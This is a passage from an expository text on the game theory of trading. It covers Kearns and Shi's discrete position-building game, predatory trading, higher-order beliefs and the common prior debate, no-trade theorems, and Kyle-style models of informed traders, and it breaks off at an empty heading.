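Formulas like these assume that firms can trade continuously and in fractions of a share. Kearns and Shi instead have firms trade whole shares in separate periods, and study how hard it is to compute what the firms should do. Even a firm that only buys, and wants ten shares over five periods, has 1,001 possible schedules, and the number grows exponentially with the number of periods.

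A firm that knows its rivals' schedules can use dynamic programming to find its best response without checking every schedule it could follow. It works backwards from the last period, when it has to buy whatever remains. For each earlier period, it considers each possible purchase and adds the cost of that purchase to the lowest cost of finishing, already calculated. The method works because earlier purchases affect later costs only through the number of shares the firm already holds. The computing time grows with the square of the number of periods.

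Finding an equilibrium is harder, because the firms' schedules have to be best responses to each other. Kearns and Shi split each firm's cost into two parts:

cost = (1 − κ/2) × temporary impact cost + κ × permanent impact cost

The permanent part here uses the average of the shares held before and after each period. On its own, the temporary part gives a potential game, meaning that one function changes by exactly as much as a firm's own cost whenever that firm changes its schedule. If the firms take turns switching to better schedules, this function keeps falling until they reach an equilibrium. The permanent part on its own gives a constant-sum game. The firms' costs always add up to half the square of their combined target, so one firm can lower its cost only by raising another's.

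At κ = 2 the temporary part disappears. This corresponds to an infinite κ in Chriss's continuous-time model, since Kearns and Shi measure temporary impact per period. Chriss finds that no equilibrium exists with permanent impact alone, because equilibrium would require the two firms' trades to cancel out at every moment, which is impossible if both are buying.

When both kinds of impact are present, firms that take turns choosing their best replies may never reach an equilibrium. Kearns and Shi show this with two firms that each want five shares over five periods, with κ = 1. One firm starts by buying 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 shares. The other's best reply is 3, 1, 0, 0, 1, to which the first replies with 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. The reply to that is 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed. This cycle occurs because the firms trade whole shares, and with fractional shares the replies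 would converge. In the continuous-time model, the replies converge if κ is below about 10.9 and move further apart if it is above, although the equilibrium formula holds in both cases.

Kearns and Shi know of no fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in their general game. Hossain and colleagues have one for their game, in which firms can buy fractions of a share and temporary impact cannot be negative. Their price rule never gives a κ above 1 on Kearns and Shi's scale.

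For the harder version, Kearns and Shi settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of schedules in which no firm would expect to do better by committing in advance to one fixed schedule. The firms' schedules may be correlated, as if a coordinator had chosen them jointly. In each round of the algorithm, every firm chooses the schedule that would have worked best against its rivals' past schedules, after adding random noise to the record. Both the number of rounds and the work per round stay manageable as the problem grows.

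In Kearns and Shi's simulations, two firms each wanted to acquire ten shares over five periods and could buy or sell up to five per period. Each value of κ was tested in 100 runs of 2,500 rounds. The firms came close to a coarse correlated equilibrium within 500 to 1,000 rounds. At κ = 0, 0.5 and 1.5, they eventually settled on one pair of schedules that formed a Nash equilibrium. At κ = 2, they kept switching among a few schedules. Above 2, their schedules became strongly correlated, and their total cost rose more slowly with κ. Kearns and Shi take this as preliminary evidence that some coordination, perhaps through the exchange, could make trading cheaper. But the saving appears only at values of κ that the price rule of Hossain and colleagues excludes.

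### Earlier market impact games

Before Chriss, economists and mathematicians had mostly studied firms that were selling. In a dissertation, Schoeneborn considers a trader who must sell a large holding quickly while others in the market know about it. Chriss's equations cover a version of this, since reversing the sign of every trade turns buyers into sellers. If κ = 3 and a firm must sell 100 shares, a rival with no target sells up to 22 shares short ahead of it and buys them back before the end, which researchers call predatory trading. The rival earns 2,876 in the model's units, and the seller's cost rises by 15 per cent, from 25,000 to 28,696.

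In Chriss's model a firm switches between buying and selling at most once. Schied and Zhang, in *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013), find that two firms may switch repeatedly when each order's effect on the price fades gradually and trading takes place at discrete times. Luo and Schied, in *Nash equilibrium for risk-averse investors in a market impact game* (2018), credit Schoeneborn with noticing this first, in markets where trading is fast enough.

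A simplified case with hardly any fading shows why this happens. Suppose two firms each want 300 shares and can trade three times. Each share bought raises the price by 1, and firms that trade at the same moment each pay half of the other's impact. Each firm pays a transaction cost of θ times the square of each order's size. If both bought all 300 shares in the first trade, the rival's impact and the transaction cost would make one more share cost a firm 150 + 600θ, and the firm could sell that share later for 300. The firm's own impact cancels out because it raises the buying and selling prices equally.

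Overbuying is therefore profitable if θ is below 1/4. But when both firms sell their surplus in the second trade, the price falls, which makes it profitable to sell too much and buy again in the third. If θ is 1/12, each firm buys 400 shares, then sells 200, then buys 100. If θ is 1/4 or more, neither firm ever sells.

Schied and Zhang prove that such a critical transaction cost also exists when impact fades over time. *High-frequency limit of Nash equilibria in a market impact game* (2015) restates the result, with at least some oscillation in the equilibrium below that cost and none at or above it. Luo and Schied extend the game to any number of risk-averse firms. They find that, with an infinite time horizon, an equilibrium exists when the transaction cost equals the critical value but may not exist at any other cost.

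## Beliefs about beliefs and the common prior

Firms that know one another's targets may still not know who else will trade. A third participant could be so large that it cares mainly about spreading its orders evenly. Chriss calls such a participant non-strategic because it follows a fixed schedule and doesn't react to anyone. Its rivals can easily plan around it if they all know it will trade. Planning is harder if they disagree about whether it exists, because each must then guess what the others expect.

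### A trader that may not appear

Chriss puts the disagreement into the firms' types. A firm's type consists of its target, the value of κ it believes in, and b, the number of shares it expects the non-strategic trader to buy. A firm that expects no such trader has b = 0. Each firm is certain of its κ and b, even though only one true κ sets the prices that all the firms pay.

If the trader buys at a constant rate, the cheapest path for a type of firm 1 satisfies

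2s̈1 + average of (s̈2 + κṡ2) + κb = 0

The average is over firm 2's types, weighted by the probabilities that this type of firm 1 assigns to them. It replaces firm 2's known path in the complete-information condition, and the extra term κb makes the firm buy faster at the start and slow down sooner. Chriss notes that the method also works for other schedules, as long as their shape is fixed in advance.

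In the two-period game with α = 2 and β = 1, a trader that buys b/2 shares in each period adds b/8 to a firm's best first purchase:

a_i = f_i/2 + (0.75 f_j − a_j)/2 + b/8

Suppose both firms want 100 shares. If it is common knowledge that the trader will buy 200, each firm buys 75 first. If it is common knowledge that there is no trader, each buys 58.3 first. A negative b represents a non-strategic seller, and if that seller sells 200 shares, each firm buys only 41.7 first.

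Now suppose that neither firm expects a trader, but firm 2 thinks there is an even chance that firm 1 expects one to buy 200 shares, and firm 1 knows this. If firm 1 did expect the trader, it would buy 87.5 shares in the first period. Firm 2 therefore expects more buying in that period and buys only 50. Firm 1 anticipates this and buys 62.5. Both firms move away from 58.3 because firm 2 thinks firm 1 might expect a trader, even though neither does.

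Chriss reaches the same conclusion from a similar example, and finds that it holds if there is any chance of such a suspicion. Suppose firm 1 thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that firm 2 is suspicious, and that otherwise firm 2 is sure that firm 1 expects no trader. Firm 1 then buys 59.5 shares first. Even if firm 2 has no suspicion, it buys 57.8 instead of 58.3, because it knows that firm 1 is allowing for the chance that it does.

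### Types for every chain of beliefs

Harsanyi showed that a few types and a prior generate an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. He left open whether every chain a firm might reasonably have corresponds to some type. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that it does.

Their construction starts with a firm's probability distribution over the relevant facts, such as the targets and the size of the non-strategic trader. Each higher level is a joint distribution over those facts and the rival's beliefs at the lower levels. The levels must agree, so a firm that gives the trader a 50 per cent chance at the first level cannot give it 30 per cent at the second.

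Mertens and Zamir collected all the chains that meet this condition and in which each firm is sure that its rival's chain meets it too, and so on. They proved that each chain is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the rival's possible chains. Harsanyi required this of a type, so the chains themselves can serve as types. Game theorists call the collection the universal type space.

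A modeller who uses types therefore doesn't rule out any coherent pattern of beliefs. But the universal type space is too large for computing trades, so in practice modellers choose a handful of types. A finite set of types can match any chain as closely as desired up to a given level. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the higher levels affect behaviour.

### Almost common knowledge

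The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that beliefs about beliefs can matter a great deal. In his electronic mail game, two players each choose A or B. In a version with illustrative numbers, the world is in an ordinary state with probability 60 per cent and in a special state otherwise. Each player earns 10 if both choose A in the ordinary state or both choose B in the special one, and nothing if both choose the wrong action. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 15 and the other earns nothing.

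Only player 1 sees the state. In the special state, her computer automatically sends an email to player 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer sent. The exchange lasts 100 messages on average, so the players usually know that the state is special, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

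They still never choose B, provided that player 1 chooses A in the ordinary state, where B can never earn her more:

1. If player 2 has received nothing, he considers the ordinary state 99.3 per cent likely and chooses A.
2. If player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, either her message or the reply got lost. Her own message is slightly the likelier, at 50.3 per cent, since a reply can get lost only if her message arrived. In that case player 2 has received nothing and chooses A. Choosing B would therefore lose her at least 2.6 on average, while A costs nothing, so she chooses A.
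3. If player 2 has sent one reply and heard nothing more, he reasons in the same way. His reply probably got lost, which leaves player 1 in the position described in step 2, so he chooses A.

The same argument applies to every number of messages. The players earn 6 on average, but could earn 10 if the state were common knowledge.

Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, distinguishes two ways in which knowledge can be almost common. In the first, everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for a large but finite number of levels. Behaviour can then differ completely from behaviour under common knowledge, as in the email game. The second is common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. Everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes this, and so on without end.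 If p is close to 1, behaviour stays close to behaviour under common knowledge.

The email problem has little effect on two firms in the two-period trading game. Each level of belief counts half as much as the one before, so a mistake of 100 shares at the tenth level changes a firm's first purchase by about 0.02 shares. In the email game, by contrast, a small change in probability can switch a player from one action to the other, and the effect does not shrink from one level to the next.

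This protection disappears when there are more firms. A firm buys half a share less in period 1 for each extra share that it expects its rivals to buy in total. In a market with ten firms, a firm that expects each of its nine rivals to buy one extra share therefore buys 4.5 fewer. If every firm reasons this way, the effect of a doubt on purchases grows with each level of beliefs until purchases reach their limits. This happens in the two-period game whenever there are at least four firms.

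### The argument over the common prior

The example with the doubtful trader departs from a full common prior. Chriss's prior covers every combination of types, but not whether the trader comes. Firm 2 is certain that the trader won't come, yet it gives a 50 per cent chance to facing a firm 1 that is certain the trader will. If one prior covered everything, firm 1 could be certain of the trader only in cases where the trader came. Firm 2 would then have to give the trader at least a 50 per cent chance of coming.

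Suppose firm 1 has found out whether the trader will come, while firm 2 thinks there is an even chance. Both firms accept these odds. The table compares the first-period purchases with those in the original example.

| | Firm 1, if it expects no trader | Firm 1, if it expects the trader | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge that there is no trader | 58.3 | | 58.3 |
| Firm 2 is sure there is no trader but thinks firm 1 may expect one | 62.5 | 87.5 | 50 |
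| One prior covers the trader too | 54.2 | 79.2 | 66.7 |

In the last two rows, firm 2 has the same doubt about firm 1. It buys less than 58.3 when it believes firm 1 would be mistaken, and more when it believes firm 1 would be right. Firm 1's reply also changes direction. The common prior therefore affects both the direction and the size of the firms' adjustments.

#### The case for a common prior

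Economists often call the assumption the Harsanyi doctrine. Morris sums it up as the view that people's beliefs differ because their information differs. Two people who knew the same things would assign the same probabilities, so if they disagree, one of them must know something the other doesn't. On this view, firm 2 should treat firm 1's confidence as evidence that a trader is coming.

Aumann used the common prior assumption in 1987 to defend equilibrium. He proved that if players share a prior and always act rationally on their information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players' actions may depend on related signals. Because the result requires no other assumptions, it answered a doubt he had raised about how players come to know one another's strategies.

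A common prior also lets a modeller study the effects of information alone, because it rules out differences of opinion that don't come from information. Economists in the 1970s realized that people who disagree because they have different information behave differently from people who just hold different opinions.

#### The case against it

Morris (1995) asks in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the standard foundation for expected utility, both come from the individual's own decisions. The theory does not require two people with the same information to assign the same probabilities, just as it does not require them to have the same tastes.

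In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul argues that if types are only a way of writing down the players' beliefs about beliefs, the common prior assumption has no clear meaning, because there was never an earlier stage at which anyone held the prior. If there was such a stage, he considers the theory "distinctively non-Bayesian". He also objects to Aumann's requirement that players have beliefs about their own actions.

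Both objections apply to trading firms, since their targets are not drawn from a known lottery and they may interpret the same evidence differently. Chriss concedes that the common prior assumption is least plausible in such settings, and disagreement among the firms about κ and about who else is trading makes it even less plausible.

Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) addresses the problem Gul raised and formulates versions of the assumption that need no earlier stage. Samet gave a test of this kind in 1998. In the earlier prior, each firm wants 0 or 200 shares and the two targets agree 80 per cent of the time. If firm 1 wants 200, it expects firm 2 to want 160 on average. If firm 2 wants 200, it expects firm 1's estimate to average 136, and firm 1 in turn expects that figure to average 121.6. The sequence converges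 to 100, and it also does so if it starts from firm 2's knowledge of its own target.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that firm 1 gives the trader a 75 per cent chance of coming and firm 2 gives it 25 per cent. A sequence that starts with firm 1's estimate stays at 75 per cent, while one that starts with firm 2's stays at 25 per cent. Samet proved that the beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when the limit of the sequence never depends on whose estimate it starts with.

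The test gives the assumption a meaning, but it cannot be carried out because it requires the entire infinite sequence. Barton Lipman proved in 2003 that if two firms have different priors but regard the same cases as possible, another model exists with a common prior and exactly the same beliefs up to any chosen finite level. Nobody could therefore discover whether such firms have a common prior by asking them about finitely many levels of belief.

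### Why private information alone does not produce trade

If people share a common prior and would not otherwise trade, private information cannot give them a reason to. This seems to conflict with everyday experience of markets.

Suppose a share is worth either 100 or 200 with equal probability. Two firms each receive a private forecast that is right three times out of four. Firm 1 receives a good forecast and values the share at 175. Firm 2, which owns the share, receives a bad forecast and values it at 125. A sale at 150 looks attractive to both.

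But firm 1 should ask why firm 2 is willing to sell. If firm 2 sells at 150 only when its forecast is bad, firm 1 can infer the bad forecast from firm 2's agreement to sell. One good and one bad forecast of equal quality cancel out, so the share is worth 150 and firm 1 gains nothing by buying it at that price. It would refuse any higher price. Firm 2 can reason the same way from firm 1's willingness to buy, and would refuse any lower price.

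The general argument has four steps:

1. Each firm trades only if it expects not to lose, given its own information and what the other's agreement reveals.
2. Averaged over all the cases in which they trade, neither firm's gain is therefore negative.
3. Whatever one firm gains, the other loses. Because they share a prior, both use the same probabilities in the average, so the two averages add up to zero. Each must be exactly zero.
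4. A risk-averse firm won't take on a gamble with an average gain of zero, so it doesn't trade.

This version assumes that the firms are in equilibrium. David Kreps (1977) and Jean Tirole (1982) extended the result to risk-neutral traders, as *Learning and Belief Based Trade* explains. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, replaced the equilibrium assumption with common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. In their theorem, risk-averse traders start from an allocation that leaves no mutually beneficial trades, and then receive private information. Any trade that meets the common knowledge condition must be zero.

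Morris's outline of the proof follows Aumann's 1976 result that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates of a probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. For example, if the two firms announced their valuations of 175 and 125, each could work out the other's forecast, and both would change their valuation to 150.

If it is common knowledge that both firms are willing to trade, firm 1 must be willing whatever private information it might have that is consistent with this event. It would then be willing even if it knew only that the event had occurred, and the same applies to firm 2. But two firms that knew only this would have the same information, and they had already made every trade that was worthwhile without private information.

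The theorem does not require a full common prior. Morris states it for traders who may disagree about how likely the share is to be worth 200, as long as they agree on how reliable the forecasts are. They have already traded on their different opinions of the share's value before the forecasts arrive, so only a disagreement about the forecasts can give them a new reason to trade.

#### When there is a reason to trade

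Private information can also stop trades that would benefit both sides. In an example from Morris, a buyer values an object slightly more than the seller does, but one of them may secretly know that it is worth much less or much more than usual. Suppose the buyer normally values it at 101 and the seller at 99, and the price is 100. A buyer without inside information thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the seller knows the object is worth 10 less.

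A buyer who is sure that an uninformed seller would trade gains 0.50 on average, because the purchase gains 1 with a probability of 95 per cent and loses 9 with a probability of 5 per cent. If the buyer thinks that an uninformed seller may refuse, the chance of gaining 1 falls, but the risk of buying from an informed seller remains. The buyer should then trade only if it thinks an uninformed seller is at least 47 per cent likely to agree. The seller must make the same calculation about the buyer. If the size of the risk isn't common knowledge, whether they trade depends on what each believes about the other's estimate, and on what each believes about those beliefs.

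Morris calls the shared belief that makes such trades possible "market confidence", and uses it to explain part of the collapse in trading of asset-backed securities in autumn 2008. Investors had treated all top-rated securities as interchangeable, and knew that others did too. Once they lost that shared understanding, trading could stop even in securities that had suffered no obvious losses. Morris lists other causes, including the natural buyers' losses.

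### Where the firms' shares come from

Firms in the position-building model trade even with a common prior because they have another reason to trade, which is to reach targets set outside the model. A firm that wants 100 shares buys 100 shares whatever it learns about its rivals, and nothing it learns changes what it thinks the stock is worth. Private information about targets affects when the firms buy and how much they pay. If every type of every firm had a target of zero, the firms would buy nothing, as the theorem predicts.

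The model also leaves out the people who sell to the firms. When two firms buy 100 shares each, somebody has to sell them 200. The price rule stands in for these sellers, who supply any quantity at the starting price plus the impact, whatever the firms' reasons for buying. A fund that needs cash to repay its investors might sell this way, but a seller who suspects that the firms have good news about earnings would not.

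A target that reflects a private forecast is hard to reconcile with a common prior. If everyone in the market shared the prior and had no other reason to trade, nobody would sell to the firms at a price that made the purchase worthwhile. The model therefore needs sellers with other motives or different priors. Permanent impact may partly represent sellers adjusting their prices for what the buyers know, but in Chriss's model it is a fixed number that sellers do not infer from the trades they see.

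### Different priors

One way to drop the common prior is to give each firm its own prior. The calculation hardly changes, because Chriss's equations for the firms' paths contain only the probabilities that each type assigns to its rival's types, and these need not come from a single matrix. The example with the doubtful trader works this way. In the earlier example where only firm 2's target is hidden, firm 1's odds are the only ones that matter, so the common prior adds only the assumption that firm 2 knows them.

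Different priors also make trade based on information possible again. In Morris's example, Alice receives a signal about which of two equally likely events will happen. She thinks the signal is right with probability 3/4, but Bob thinks the probability is 2/3. They agree that Bob will pay her $24 if the signal is right and she will pay him $60 if it is wrong. Alice expects to gain 18 − 15 = $3, and Bob expects to gain 20 − 16 = $4. Each knows what the other believes, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to bet, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the signal.

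Morris thinks economists need models of this kind to study financial markets, because the volume of trade is too large to explain without differences in belief. He would keep the lesson that traders should learn from one another's willingness to trade, and look to psychology, including overconfidence, to explain why their beliefs differ.

The usual objection to dropping the common prior is that a modeller who can choose everyone's priors can produce any result. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and looks for results that hold without a common prior. Still, the table above shows how much the choice of priors can matter. Two assumptions about firm 2's view of the trader move its purchase in opposite directions, so a modeller who drops the common prior needs some evidence to choose between them.

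Yossi Feinberg proved in 2000 that, under certain technical conditions, people have a common prior if and only if they cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement. Morris describes this as bad news for anyone who wants an independent reason to believe the no-trade theorem. Assuming a common prior comes close to assuming that people will never agree to trade on private information alone.

### Predictions for any private information

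A modeller can instead keep the prior over the facts and make no assumption about what each firm knows. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) ask which outcomes could occur in equilibrium under some information structure, meaning what the players know about the facts and about one another's beliefs. They point out that the information structure is very hard to observe because it is in people's minds.

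Bergemann and Morris imagine a mediator who knows all the facts and privately tells each player what to do. In the trading game, the mediator would tell each firm how many shares to buy first. A firm told to buy 75 shares can draw conclusions about its rival's target and instructions. If no firm can lower its expected cost by disobeying, and the facts occur with the probabilities in the prior, the joint distribution of facts and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris show that these distributions are exactly the ones that Bayesian equilibria can produce across all information structures.

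For games with many similar players and quadratic payoffs, they find that the average action is the same in every such equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the two-period trading game, because each firm's best purchase is a linear function of what it expects. Averaging the best-response formula over all cases removes the firms' private information and leaves only the average targets and purchases. So in the earlier example with a hidden target, firm 1's first purchase averages 58.3 shares whether or not its rival's target is common knowledge.

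Costs do depend on the information, and in that example firm 1 paid less on average when the target was common knowledge. Bergemann and Morris use their method to find the information structure that is best for the players. Earlier work found that firms uncertain about demand never want to share what they know. When Bergemann and Morris allow for more kinds of private information, the firms may do best by sharing some of it.

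The approach also shows what a researcher can learn from data on the players' actions and the facts, without seeing what the players knew. Bergemann and Morris find that the researcher can work out the sign of some of the game's parameters, but cannot tell whether a player does more or less of something when it expects others to do more. A researcher with data on orders and targets would have similar trouble telling whether firms avoid their rivals or rush to buy before them.

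Bergemann and Morris still assume a common prior, and the average purchase depends on it. When the firms share a prior about whether the trader exists, each initially buys 66.7 shares on average. When firm 2 is sure that there is no trader but suspects that firm 1 expects one, the averages under firm 2's beliefs are 75 shares for firm 1 and 50 for firm 2.

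## Trades that reveal private information

In the position-building game, each firm fixes its whole schedule before trading starts, the price follows a set formula, and nobody learns anything during trading. But in most markets, participants draw conclusions from prices. Heavy buying may mean that somebody has good news about the company, or that a large buyer has only just begun. A firm that expects others to reason like this has a reason to disguise its orders, and the others have a reason to allow for the disguise.

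### Equilibrium when beliefs change

A Bayesian equilibrium asks only that each type's plan be the best one given its beliefs at the start. When firms move several times and see prices in between, game theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which adds two conditions:

1. At every point in the game, each firm's strategy for the rest of the game minimises its expected cost, given what it believes by then and what the others' strategies are.
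2. Each firm updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, using what it has seen and the strategies that the others follow in the equilibrium.

The earlier example with a hidden target shows why both are needed. Firm 2 wanted 0 or 200 shares with equal probability, and bought 8.3 or 108.3 respectively in period 1. Suppose trading continues for many periods, and other people's random orders have a standard deviation of 50 shares. Firm 1 subtracts its own purchase from the total implied by the price and finds that everyone else bought 80 shares. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that firm 2 wants 200 shares from 50 to 70 per cent.

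If firm 1 reasons this way, a firm 2 that wants 200 shares can mislead it by first buying only 58.3 shares instead of the expected 108.3. When the random orders cancel out, firm 1 sees 58.3, which is halfway between the two amounts it expects, so it still puts the probability that firm 2 wants 200 shares at 50 per cent. Buying 108.3 may then no longer be firm 2's best choice, in which case firm 1 is applying Bayes' rule to the wrong strategy. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, firm 1 expects firm 2 to disguise its demand exactly as much as firm 2 finds worthwhile.

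### One auction with informed firms

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market for one share in which only an informed firm knows the share's value, v. The others know that v is normally distributed around p_0 with standard deviation σ_v, so σ_v measures the firm's information advantage. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to v, and their combined order is random with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u.

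Market makers take the other side of all the orders. They see only the total, so they cannot tell an informed purchase from a random one. Because they compete with one another, they set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total, and break even on average.

The no-trade theorem from the previous section would rule out trade if the market included only the informed firm and the market makers. The noise traders make trade possible because they are willing to lose money.

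Kyle solves the model for one informed firm, and the same steps work for n firms that all know v:

1. Suppose that market makers set the price at p_0 + λy, where y is the total order and λ is the price sensitivity, the rise in price for each extra share ordered.
2. If firm i buys x_i and each of the others buys x, firm i expects a profit of x_i [v − p_0 − λx_i − λ(n − 1)x]. Setting the derivative to zero, and then setting x_i equal to x because the firms are alike, gives x = (v − p_0)/(λ(n + 1)).
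3. The informed firms together therefore buy b(v − p_0), where b = n/(λ(n + 1)), and the total order is that amount plus noise.
4. For normal variables, Bayes' rule makes the expected value a straight line in the total order, with slope bσ_v²/(b²σ_v² + σ_u²). The market makers' rule is correct only if this slope is λ.

Substituting b into the last condition gives λ²σ_u² = σ_v² n/(n + 1)², and so

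λ = (√n/(n + 1)) × σ_v/σ_u

On average the informed firms make a total profit of

(√n/(n + 1)) × σ_v × σ_u

This is 0.50 of σ_v σ_u for one firm, 0.47 for two and 0.29 for ten. The noise traders lose the same amount.

For example, suppose p_0 is 100, σ_v is 10, σ_u is 1,000 shares, and the share turns out to be worth 110.

| Informed firms | Price rise per 1,000 shares ordered | Each firm buys | Expected price | Average total profit |
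|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1,000 | 105.0 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 707 | 106.7 | 4,714 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 316 | 109.1 | 2,875 |

A single firm stops buying when the price is halfway to the true value, because each further share would raise the price of all the others it is buying. With n firms, the price moves n/(n + 1) of the way to the true value. Competing firms order more shares in total on the same news, so each share ordered is a weaker sign of good news and moves the price less.

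Kyle's λ corresponds to permanent impact in Hossain and colleagues' price rule, but it depends on who is in the market and what they know. In their rule, an extra share moves the price by the same amount however many firms are buying. A firm that buys to meet a target set for outside reasons would count as a noise trader in Kyle's model. Its orders carry no information about the value, yet they raise the price because market makers cannot tell them apart from informed orders.

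#### Why worse information can pay

Competition between informed firms can reduce their profits so much that they earn more when each knows less. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Imperfect Competition in Sequential Auction Markets*, Boco, Germain and Rousseau (2014) give each firm a signal equal to the value plus an independent error. With ten firms and one auction, total profit is highest, at 0.37 σ_v σ_u, when the error's variance is 3.5 times that of the value. If all the firms know the value exactly, total profit is 0.29 σ_v σ_u. Independent errors raise profits here because each firm has a different signal, so the firms compete less aggressively. When there are few firms and few auctions, errors only reduce profits.

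### One informed firm over many auctions

With several auctions, an informed firm's early orders affect the prices at which it can trade later. Suppose there are two auctions, and noise traders place a fresh random order of the same typical size as before in each. Under Kyle's equations and the numbers above, a firm that knows the share is worth 110 buys 667 shares in the first auction and expects to buy 832 in the second.

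A firm that ignored the second auction would buy 1,083 shares in the first. Its expected profit there would rise from 4,617 to 5,416, but its expected profit in the second auction would fall from 4,159 to 2,784, because market makers would have learned more. Holding back therefore raises total expected profit by 576, or about 7 per cent.

Kyle shows that as the auctions become so frequent that trading is continuous, information enters the price at a constant rate and λ stays the same throughout. By the end, the price reflects everything the firm knew.

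The firm limits its purchase but does not need to add random orders, because the noise traders' orders already help to conceal its own. It takes the market makers' pricing rule as given, so a random order would only move its purchase away from the best amount (Vives, 2009, *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*).

That changes if the firm has to disclose each trade afterwards, as US law requires of company insiders. Market makers could then work out the value from the first trade. Vives describes a 2001 model by Steven Huddart, John Hughes and Carolyn Levine in which the insider responds by randomising. With two auctions and the same numbers, in the first it buys 707 shares, plus or minus a random quantity with a standard deviation of 707. Its average total profit falls from 8,776 to 7,071.

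### Rivals with the same information

A second firm with the same information removes most of the reason to wait. If firm 1 holds back, firm 2 can buy at the low price and push it up before firm 1 trades again. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that such firms trade so aggressively that prices reflect most of their shared information very quickly. This pattern already appears in the two-auction example when it is solved for two firms. The orders are the totals for all informed firms when the share is worth 110.

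| | One informed firm | Two firms that both know the value |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the first auction | 667 | 1,137 |
| Expected order in the second auction | 832 | 934 |
| Uncertainty removed after the first auction | 31% | 56% |
| Uncertainty removed after the second auction | 65% | 85% |
| Average total profit | 8,776 | 8,073 |

Uncertainty here means the variance of the value given what market makers have seen. The two firms each earn 4,036, but would each earn 4,388 if they could agree to share the single firm's plan. Like the firms in the position-building game, they buy earlier than would be most profitable for them.

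Holden and Subrahmanyam found that as the time between auctions shrinks towards zero, the price comes to reflect the firms' information immediately. They conjectured that no equilibrium in linear strategies exists with continuous trading. Back, Cao and Willard confirmed this in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* (2000).

Risk aversion can either strengthen the race to trade or stop it. Vives reports that risk-averse firms with identical information rush even more, because trading early protects them from later price swings caused by noise traders. But in the model of Sastry and Thompson (2019), more news about the value arrives at each auction. A firm that has already bought bears the risk of that news, so even firms with the same information may wait.

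### Rivals with different information

Informed firms seldom know exactly the same things. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each firm its own noisy signal and let the signals be correlated to any degree. They computed examples in which the firms first race to trade (the "rat race") and then, after enough auctions, become reluctant to trade (the "waiting game"). Back and colleagues later solved the continuous-time version exactly.

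The change happens because trading alters the correlation between the firms' signals. Suppose two firms trade a share whose value depends on the average of their signals. Market makers see only total orders, so they learn about the average but not about either signal. Once they know the average fairly well, a firm whose signal lies above it can infer that its rival's lies below it. The firms' remaining private information then points in opposite directions, so one thinks the share is too cheap and the other thinks it is too expensive.

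For two firms, the point at which this happens has a simple formula. If the signals start with correlation c, their correlation given the prices turns negative once prices have removed more than

2c/(1 + c)

of the variance of the average. With c = 0.5 this is 67 per cent, and with c = 0.8 it is 89 per cent. Uncorrelated signals become negatively correlated from the first auction. With c = 1 the formula gives 100 per cent, so the signals stay identical and the race never ends.

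Firms with similar signals race to trade because each expects the other to use the same information. When their remaining information points in opposite directions, each firm instead prefers that the other reveal its information first. A rival can subtract its own order from the total, so, as Vives explains, a firm that trades aggressively reveals more to its rival than to the market makers.

Competition between informed firms can leave prices less accurate than a monopoly would. Back and colleagues prove that from some date onwards, the price would have reflected more of the private information if a single firm had held it all. When firms compete, much of the information is still hidden near the end of trading, so market makers protect themselves by making prices increasingly sensitive to orders, and trading becomes almost prohibitively expensive.

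The order of the phases depends on the signals. In the model of Boco and colleagues, each signal contains an error, so even all the signals together don't reveal the exact value. When the errors are small, the firms race in every auction. When the errors are larger, the firms wait first and race only in the last auctions, and when the errors are very large, the firms only wait. This waiting has a different cause, because it occurs while the signals are still positively correlated. The equilibrium also requires that the errors not be too large.

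*Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) allows almost any pattern of correlation among the value, the signals and the other random quantities, but it covers only one auction, and the race and the waiting game both need several auctions.

### Information about many assets

In all these models the informed firms trade one stock and know something about its value. A real firm may instead know that a price will swing widely without knowing in which direction. *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game* (Keller and Tseng, 2026) extends Kyle's one-auction model to such cases by using a continuum of assets, each paying out in one possible future state of the world. If the state is a stock's future price, combinations of ordinary options can reproduce these assets, so the informed firm can be thought of as trading a full range of options.

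The firm learns the probability of every state from its signal and may order any amount of each asset. Noise traders place independent random orders across the range. The market makers see the total order for each asset, update their beliefs about the signal, and set all the prices at once. An order for one option can therefore move the price of another.

This makes both sides' problems infinite-dimensional, because the firm chooses an entire function and the market makers respond to another. Keller and Tseng show that the game is equivalent to a simpler one that doesn't include the details of the assets or the noise. Solving one equation for a single number then gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which reduces to Kyle's when there is one asset. The model has only one informed firm and one round of trading, so it doesn't show whether rivals would race in some options and wait in others.

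### Inferring how much a firm still has to trade

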